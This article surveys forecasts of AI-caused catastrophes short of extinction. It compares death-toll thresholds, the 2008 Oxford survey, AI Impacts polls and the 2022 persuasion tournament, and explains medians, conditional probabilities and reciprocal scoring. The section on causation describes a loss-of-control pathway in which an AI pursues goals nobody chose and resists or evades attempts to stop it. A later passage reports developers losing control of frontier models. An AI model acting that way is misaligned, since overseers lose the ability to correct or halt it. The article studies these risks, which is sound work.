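# Expert and Superforecaster Estimates of AI Catastrophes Short of Extinction

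## Severity thresholds and the forecasters who were asked

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a stated size by a stated date. The best-known ones concern human extinction, but researchers have also asked about smaller disasters, from an accident that kills 50 people to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. An intermediate-scale AI catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster that is large by ordinary standards but does not cause human extinction. No AI disaster has yet killed a million people, so researchers cannot estimate the risk from historical records. Instead, they ask subject experts and people who have forecast other things well.

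Five studies supply most of the numbers. The oldest, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), reports an informal questionnaire from a conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which participants wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the institute later summarised the AI questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) covers epidemics and how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might help someone start one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, a survey in rounds in which anonymous participants see the group's answers and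 may revise their own. The fifth is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. From 19 May to 10 June 2026 its participants answered the questions about catastrophe, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results.

### The thresholds

Each study set at least one severity threshold, the minimum harm an event needs in order to count.

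| Severity threshold | Study and date of forecasts | Period covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP, 2026 | To the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | Epidemic study, 2025 | Any one year | *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* |
| At least 1 million deaths | Oxford survey, 2008 | Before 2100 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
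| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale | Delphi study, 2025 | Five years, to 2030 | Saeri and colleagues |
| Over 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) dead within five years, counting only those living when the five years began | XPT, 2022; LEAP, 2026 | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Hadshar; Forecasting Research Institute |
| At least 1 billion deaths | Oxford survey, 2008 | Before 2100 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
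| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | XPT, 2022 | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Hadshar |

The Oxford questionnaire had a further column for human extinction, with no population figure attached.

Studies define "catastrophic" differently. The threshold is 1 million deaths in the Delphi study and roughly 800 million in the XPT. Saeri and colleagues give this difference as a reason the two sets of probabilities are hard to compare.

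Monetary damage also complicates the ranking, because either deaths or damage can meet some thresholds. A cyberattack that destroyed $150 billion of property and killed nobody would meet both LEAP's lowest threshold and the Delphi study's, although the death tolls in their definitions differ by a factor of 20,000. It would not meet the Oxford survey's threshold, which requires 1 million deaths. The Delphi figures therefore cover events that meet either criterion, not only those that kill a million people.

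The studies also count deaths differently. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how many people superintelligent AI would kill in total before 2100, which could include many separate episodes, but for pandemics they asked only about the single biggest. The 10% threshold covers deaths within a five-year period, so a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity over thirty years might never meet it. The number of deaths needed to meet it also changes with population. That number is now somewhat below the Oxford survey's 1 billion, and would equal it if the population reached 10 billion.

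### Why probability cannot rise with severity

If we set aside financial damage, the thresholds are nested, so an event that kills a billion people also counts at every lower level, such as a million deaths or 50. A consistent forecaster therefore can't assign a higher probability to reaching a higher death threshold than a lower one, provided the cause and the deadline stay the same.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 equally likely ways the century could go. In 200 of them, AI causes a disaster that kills at least 50 people. In 60 of those 200, the death toll reaches 1 million; in 20 of those 60, it exceeds a tenth of humanity; and in 4 of those 20, fewer than 5,000 people survive. The forecaster's probabilities for these four outcomes are then 20%, 6%, 2% and 0.4%.

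Subtracting the probability of a higher threshold from that of a lower one gives the probability that the worst disaster falls between them. The chance that the century's worst AI disaster kills at least a million people but no more than a tenth of humanity is therefore 6% minus 2%, or 4%. Someone who thinks that any AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone else should give at least a billion deaths and extinction the same probability.

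The 4 futures that end in extinction count among the 200 that pass the 50-death mark, whether or not a smaller disaster comes first. A high probability at a low threshold is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that smaller disasters would give early warning.

The rule also applies only within one set of answers. Studies differ in their respondents, the year they were conducted and the period their forecasts cover, so one can report a higher estimate for a worse disaster than another does for a milder one without anyone contradicting themselves.

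### Cumulative and conditional probability

Most of these forecasts are cumulative, meaning they give the chance that something happens by a stated year. A forecast for 2100 includes the risk counted in the forecast for 2050, so it can't be lower. If a forecaster gives 1% by 2030, 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, the risk is 2 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and 3 points between 2050 and 2100. The later period has more total risk but less per year, 0.06 points compared with 0.1.

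The period a forecast covers depends on when it was made as well as on its end date. "By 2030" meant about eight years to an XPT participant in 2022 and about four and a half to a LEAP panellist in June 2026.

Respondents in the epidemic study estimated a yearly risk instead. If that risk is a constant 1%, the chance of avoiding the event for 25 years is 0.99 to the 25th power, or about 78%, so the cumulative risk is about 22%. For small risks over short periods, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives a close approximation.

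A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the assumption that another happens. The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A. In the invented example above, the chance of extinction given a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The unconditional chance of extinction is only 0.4%, so confusing the two would change the estimate by a factor of fifty.

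LEAP asked two kinds of conditional question. One was when a major AI-driven event would happen, assuming it happened by 2050. Converting an answer to an overall probability requires multiplying it by the forecaster's probability that the event happens by 2050. For example, a forecaster who gives the event a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance of happening by 2035 if it happens by 2050, gives it a 20% overall chance by 2035. The other kind asked about the risk of catastrophe under slow and under rapid AI progress. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% under rapid progress and 1% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, estimates an overall risk of 2.8%.

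The gap between the two scenarios may reflect more than the danger that faster progress adds. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the conditions "partially" identify this added risk. A world of rapid progress might also have, for example, weaker regulation or fiercer rivalry between states, and a forecaster's estimate for that world would include the effects of those differences.

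### Median and mean

A group's forecast is a single number computed from many individual forecasts. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people put the risk of some disaster at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.5%, the median and mean are both 2%. If the last person answers 43.5% instead, the mean rises to 10%, which isn't close to any of the five answers, while the median stays at 2%.

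Forecasts of catastrophe are often lopsided, because answers can go far above a typical 1% or 2% but cannot go below zero. Whether a study reports the mean or the median can therefore matter more than who the forecasters are. LEAP, the XPT and the Oxford survey report medians. The Delphi study reports means, which is one reason to expect higher numbers from it.

There are arguments for both the median and the mean. According to Murphy and colleagues, research on combining forecasts has repeatedly found that a simple median does well. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares the two directly on a public set of forecasting questions, using an error score where lower is better. For highly accurate forecasters the scores were nearly the same, 0.1110 for the median and 0.1123 for the mean. For the general public the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586, as one would expect if the median discards careless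 answers. The case for the mean is that a minority may be right. A reader who thinks each of the five people above is equally likely to have the correct number should adopt the mean, 10%. The test questions don't show which method is better for very rare events, where the disagreement may depend entirely on a few high answers.

A practical advantage of means is that they add up to 100% when each person's answers do, while medians may not. LEAP switches to means for such questions. Subtracting or dividing medians can also mislead, because the person in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on the next. To estimate AI's share of all catastrophic risk, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the ratio for each respondent, then took the median of those ratios.

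### Superforecasters and domain experts

Murphy and colleagues describe two ways to earn the title "superforecaster." The first is to finish in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The second is to have a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, an online tournament about geopolitics. Most superforecasters qualified through the IARPA tournament, and their accuracy held up over several years, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

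There is no such test for a "domain expert", and the studies chose their experts in different ways, so "experts believe" could refer to any of several groups. LEAP sought people a policymaker would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The Delphi study sought specialists in AI risk and required at least two years in a relevant post or three substantial research contributions. The epidemic study recruited experts in biology and biosecurity, whose main field was not AI. In the XPT, experts came from several fields that bear on existential risk. The Oxford respondents were simply attendees at a conference on global catastrophes.

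Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the two groups of forecasters in the XPT specialists and generalists. Specialists can tell a plausible route to disaster from a fanciful one. Saeri and colleagues chose domain experts for this reason, because they wanted to compare 24 kinds of AI risk and thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell them apart. They accept that the experts may be less well calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.) They also suspect that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk worry about it more than their colleagues do. People who make a career of the subject may also be more worried than others, since worry is a reason to choose that career.

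Superforecasters bring habits of judgement that have worked elsewhere, and Hadshar suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink. But their record consists mainly of short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar says there is little evidence on whether their skill carries over to a technical field, a horizon of decades or an event without precedent. Because no one can wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, the XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

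### What "caused by AI" covers

An AI can contribute to a disaster in at least three ways. In misuse, a person uses it as a weapon or an adviser. In an accident, it fails at a job people have given it, such as running a power grid. In loss of control, it pursues goals that nobody chose and resists or evades attempts to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) splits loss of control into sudden and gradual forms and adds environmental and geopolitical risks.

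The questions cover different parts of this range. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about people "killed by superintelligent AI", which excludes every disaster involving an ordinary system. LEAP's lower threshold concerns an "AI-driven" event, and its panellists had in mind causes such as faulty infrastructure, cyberattacks, transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. For the 10% threshold, LEAP asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which sounds stricter, though nobody has a precise test for "directly".

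If a small group designed a virus with a chatbot's help and killed 2 million people, the deaths could fall into two of the Delphi study's categories. Saeri and colleagues separate deliberate human use of AI from dangers inherent in what AI can do, but say that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. On the Oxford questionnaire, the same deaths would go under engineered pandemics, with no mention of AI. The epidemic study would count them whether or not a chatbot had helped. Its participants didn't have to attribute epidemics to AI, because they estimated the risk of any human-caused epidemic and then how that risk would change if language models reached certain abilities.

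The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the outcome it describes hardly changes. In a large survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put. That result concerns phrasing in general, and the best evidence on the causal clause in particular is a disagreement among LEAP's panellists. Some wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If the first group is right, forecasts of "AI-caused" disaster could rise over the years merely because AI is in use everywhere, even if forecasters expect the same number of deaths.

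## The 2008 Oxford survey and later polls of AI researchers

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, hosted the four-day conference that produced the oldest of these forecasts. According to *Conference*, the Oxford Martin School's notice of the event, it brought together scholars from many disciplines and covered topics including nuclear terrorism, pandemics, nanotechnology, asteroids and supernovae.

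Sandberg and Bostrom report median guesses of a 10% chance that superintelligent AI kills at least 1 million people before 2100, a 5% chance that it kills at least 1 billion, and a 5% chance that it causes human extinction. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

These percentages allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligent AI before 2100. The questionnaire had no question about that, so we can't tell how dangerous participants thought such a system would be if it arrived. Someone who gave extinction 5% might have thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then killing everyone, or a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Some participants advised against funding technologies such as AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people controlled them.

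### Equal medians at a billion deaths and at extinction

AI was the only one of the eight listed hazards with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants may have expected any AI capable of killing a billion people to kill the rest as well, but the medians can't establish this.

Suppose five participants put the probability of a billion deaths at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% and, in the same order, the probability of extinction at 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 6% and 10%. Both medians are 5%, even though four of the five thought extinction was less likely than a billion deaths. The mean is 13.6% for a billion deaths and 4.5% for extinction.

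If an odd number of people answer both questions consistently and both medians are 5%, it follows only that at least one person answered 5% to both. More than half must have given extinction at least 5%, and more than half must have given a billion deaths at most 5%, so at least one person did both. A consistent person can't rate extinction as more likely than a billion deaths, so that person must have answered 5% both times.

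Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, with a bar at each median. The dots show how widely participants disagreed at each threshold, but they aren't labelled by participant, so a reader can't compare one person's answers across thresholds to learn whether that person expected a billion deaths to end in extinction. Rounding may also have hidden differences, since a participant who thought 6% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction could easily have written 5% for both.

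### Cautions and missing details

Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" for several reasons. One is that they left blank answers out of the medians, although some blanks may have meant zero. Leaving them out could by itself have made the two medians equal. For example, if five people's real estimates of extinction risk were 0%, 0%, 2%, 5% and 10%, the median would be 2%. If the two who thought extinction impossible skipped the question, the median would be 5%.

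They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more total probability when its parts appear separately. The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, slightly less than the 19% for all causes, so the totals show no obvious sign of it. This is a weak check, because medians need not add up and two of the categories, all wars and nuclear wars, overlap. Another worry is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind, since the participants were attending a conference full of examples.

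The report does not give the number of respondents, the share of attendees who took part or the respondents' fields. The number matters because one or two different answers could move a median from 5% to 10% among a dozen people, but almost certainly not among two hundred. Sandberg and Bostrom also don't discuss self-selection, an obvious concern at a conference on global catastrophes. The participants came from a wide range of disciplines, so many were presumably guessing about AI from outside the field.

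### Polls without death tolls

Later pollsters reached far more people and chose them more carefully, but most dropped the intermediate thresholds. One Oxford poll, which the security company Sophos covered in *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), sorted the effects of AI on humanity into five categories from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe). An AI accident that killed 10 million people doesn't clearly fit any of them. "Extremely bad" received 18%, and the next worst category, "on balance bad", received 13%.

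The best-known of these polls are those Katja Grace has led for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Nearly everyone answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions.

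| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

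Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, yet its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, with a mean of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI in general. No individual gave inconsistent answers, because each person saw only one version of the question. But random assignment should have produced groups with similar opinions, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to picture.

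The 9% mean in the first row is also surprising. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and the question assumes that very capable machines will arrive, so one would expect a higher number. The mean may be low because respondents also had to assign probability to four other outcomes, two of them good.

Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median held steady between the last two surveys even though the mean fell from 14% to 9% and respondents moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. A different team asked AI researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019 and got a median of 2% for the worst. The steady 5% could reflect a settled opinion, or a habit of writing "5%" for anything unlikely but not negligible.

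These are the latest figures from the series. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but her October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts still lists the results as "coming soon".

None of the figures can be matched to a death toll. Severe and permanent disempowerment might leave billions of people alive, and Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She suspects the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in other outcomes. The five-outcome question is also a poor measure of smaller disasters because it concerns AI's overall long-run impact. A respondent who expected AI to kill 5 million people in 2040 and then cure most diseases could reasonably choose "on balance good".

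Grace and colleagues also asked about less extreme dangers, but did not ask for probabilities. Of 1,345 respondents, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether people chose those answers because they thought the scenario was likely or because they thought it would be terrible.

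### Who answers, and what they know

Critics have focused on who responds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers complaints that earlier rounds had too few respondents to represent the field, and that AI Impacts has ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Grace's main defence is that the invitation did not mention risk. It described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 per person to attract researchers with no special interest. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

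AI Impacts also tested this more directly by looking at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so the overall median can't be the result of worried enthusiasts being more likely to reply. This rules out the most obvious source of bias, but the 85% who never replied may still have differed from respondents in other ways.

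The same result also raises doubts about how much expertise the typical answer reflects, since people who have barely considered the question give it too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI who are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting. However, more reflection doesn't seem to reassure people, as respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

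### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

One poll of researchers did set its threshold below extinction. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. Respondents said whether they agreed that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly.

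The 36% figure is the share of respondents who found such a catastrophe plausible, not the probability of one. A researcher who put the risk at 1% might agree or disagree, depending on what "plausible" meant to them. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary of the results, also describes a wide range of interpretations of the event in the comments, including a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and sets off a weapons launch. Some respondents said that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates serious concern about AI. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions" at all.

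The sample also included only 327 of the roughly 6,300 people who met the publication requirement, and it leaned towards Americans and Twitter users. The incentive was a $10 donation to charity.

AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey at almost the same time, from June to August, and 48% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance should also find a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, so one would expect at least as much agreement in the other poll. The two groups came from different conferences, and the AI Impacts question had no deadline and assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason not to assume that the share of "concerned" researchers in any one poll holds for the whole profession.

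### A 2026 poll with a threshold of 10 million deaths

A recent survey again defined catastrophe by a death toll, but it polled national security professionals instead of AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them, including former officials and military officers, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Its report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. About 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050, so the median answer was below 5%.

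Unusually, the survey also asked how much risk respondents would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the probability of catastrophe at or above their own limit. The press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes that limit as the risk respondents would tolerate to maintain American leadership in AI. Many must therefore have set it quite low. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, says that developers lost control of frontier models in incidents after the survey closed, and that these incidents would have influenced the answers.

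The sample is small, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project. But the question specifies a death toll, a cause and a date, and none of the large polls of AI researchers has a question this specific about a disaster short of extinction.

### Answers given once, without discussion

None of these polls required respondents to defend their answers to someone who disagreed. AI Impacts paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, and its survey took about 15 minutes. Answers given this way can depend heavily on the form of the question. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, Karger and his team found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and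 answered in the form "1 in X".

Grace doubts that the AI researchers' 5% stands for a probability as small as 0.0001%. A person who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. This seems right for people who already had a probability in mind, but many respondents may not have had one until they took the survey.

The polls can refute claims about what researchers believe, even if the answers are poor forecasts. Grace points out that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that thousands of answers disprove this.

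There is some evidence that people new to the subject hold such estimates less firmly than self-described experts do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put a version of the AI Impacts question to 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was the speaker. The audience had chosen to come, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which helps explain why their median began at around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. By the end it was around 70%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered theirs. A sceptical speaker might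 well have lowered the newcomers' estimates.

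## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike respondents to those polls, XPT participants spent months defending their forecasts against people who disagreed. The forecasts became final on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they reflect beliefs from an earlier period of AI. When participants gave examples of surprising progress, they cited GPT-3, a language model that had learned simple arithmetic without being programmed to.

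Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 who study long-run risks to humanity in general.

### Four stages of forecasting and argument

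Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the first stage, participants made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the two groups began to debate. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own again.

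Teams wrote joint summaries of their arguments, but each member kept a separate forecast, and no team had to agree on a number.

All participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer the rest. Matt Clancy writes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

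The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Team members voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. Participants wrote more than 5 million words in total. Teammates' votes are an imperfect measure of persuasion, though, because people may find an explanation useful when it supports what they already think.

### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

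The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses for short-range questions in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect to earn the most by stating the probability they really believe.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and only those two predictions could earn them money.

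Suppose the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 2%, the experts' is 12%, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points. (This formula is only for illustration.) Ana believes the risk is 20%, but she predicts 3% for the superforecasters and 10% for the experts. Her errors are 1 and 2 points, so her penalty is 5. Ben believes the risk is 2% and assumes the experts mostly agree with him, so he predicts 2% and 4%. His errors are 0 and 8 points, so his penalty is 64. Ana wins even though her own belief is far from both medians and Ben's matches the superforecasters', because the score depends only on how well each of them predicted the medians, not on whether their own beliefs are right.

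This game rewards accuracy only indirectly. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, explains that if each forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best prediction of their answers is the most accurate answer. This reasoning depends on whom the forecasters have to predict. Karger points out that someone asked to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject might sensibly say 50%, whatever the truth.

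*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. About 1,500 members of the public were randomly divided into three groups. One received no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups that could earn money were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-range questions, but no one can run the same experiment on forecasts for 2100.

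Hadshar lists financial incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary surveys, but the medians the institute mainly reports come from personal forecasts, which earned no money on the long-range questions. The incentives could have improved those forecasts only indirectly, by making people think about the subject and about why others might disagree.

### The forecasts for AI

Karger says the organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier discussions of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The catastrophe question used the 10% threshold, and the extinction question asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Each question had three deadlines.

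| Outcome | Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

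In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grows with time and reaches almost 10 points for catastrophe by 2100. The ratio matters to someone multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake, because the experts' 3% for 2100 gives an answer about eight times larger than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% needs to know that the superforecasters thought it was already below that level and the experts did not.

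The experts' medians are less certain than they look because they are based on only about 30 people's estimates. Even if those 30 were a random sample of a larger population of experts, a 95% confidence interval for that population's median would run from about the 10th-lowest to the 21st-lowest estimate. That range can be wide when estimates differ by factors of ten or more.

The smallest figures may also be unreliable as exact estimates. Members of the public gave far lower estimates after Karger's team showed them the odds of rare events. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it, so their answers may have meant little more than "very unlikely". As of September 2024, the team hadn't tried such lists with the superforecasters or experts. The effect might be smaller for these groups because they are more used to probabilities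 or to the subject, but a forecast of 0.0001% could still depend heavily on how the question presents the options.

The two groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, to exist by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The groups disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this helps explain their disagreement about risk, because people can agree that AI will become very capable and still disagree about whether it will spread gradually under regulation or transform everything at once.

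Superforecasters prioritised AI despite their low estimates of the danger. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both times, superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. This is consistent with the low estimates, because a forecaster can consider a risk small and still think that too few people are working on it.

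### People who predicted others well gave lower estimates

Hadshar separately reports the medians for the top fifth of each group in reciprocal scoring.

| Group | Respondents | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
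| All AI experts | 29–30 | 5% | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 5 | 0.5% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

These results favour the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers are also better at predicting the distant future. There is some evidence that such people make more accurate short-range forecasts. But the experts' row comes from five people, so each median in it is one person's answer.

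Superforecasters scored higher than the experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have come from knowing what their friends would say rather than from knowing more about AI.

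That explains the difference between the groups better than the pattern within them, since the best-scoring superforecasters also gave lower estimates than other superforecasters. Another possible reason is that people tend to assume others think as they do. In the journal article about the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that people who were especially worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. An expert who believed the risk was 40% and guessed that fellow experts would say 30% would have scored badly, because the experts' median was 12%. That expert would have misjudged the other experts' opinions, but 40% could still be the best estimate of the risk. This can't be the full explanation either, because someone with an unusually low estimate should guess too low for the same reason.

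### Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070

Superforecasters might have given low numbers because they doubted that very powerful AI would exist this century. To partly test this, a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or that transform the world to a comparable degree. Another question asked them to assume "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI in a world where annual economic output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The answers came from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts.

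| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption (same people's tournament forecasts) | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' median estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI would arrive, but only to 1%. The typical superforecaster thought humanity would very probably survive at least thirty years alongside machines that could do all human work. Doubts about when AGI will arrive therefore explain only part of the difference between the groups.

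The increase may be an artefact of the wording. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later survey asked for "the probability of human extinction" and named no cause. Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of AI-caused extinction, and many respondents probably read the question that way too, given what came just before it. But the superforecasters' tournament forecast for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%. If some respondents took the question literally, part of the rise from 0.225% came from including nuclear war and other dangers, and AGI had a smaller effect than it seems.

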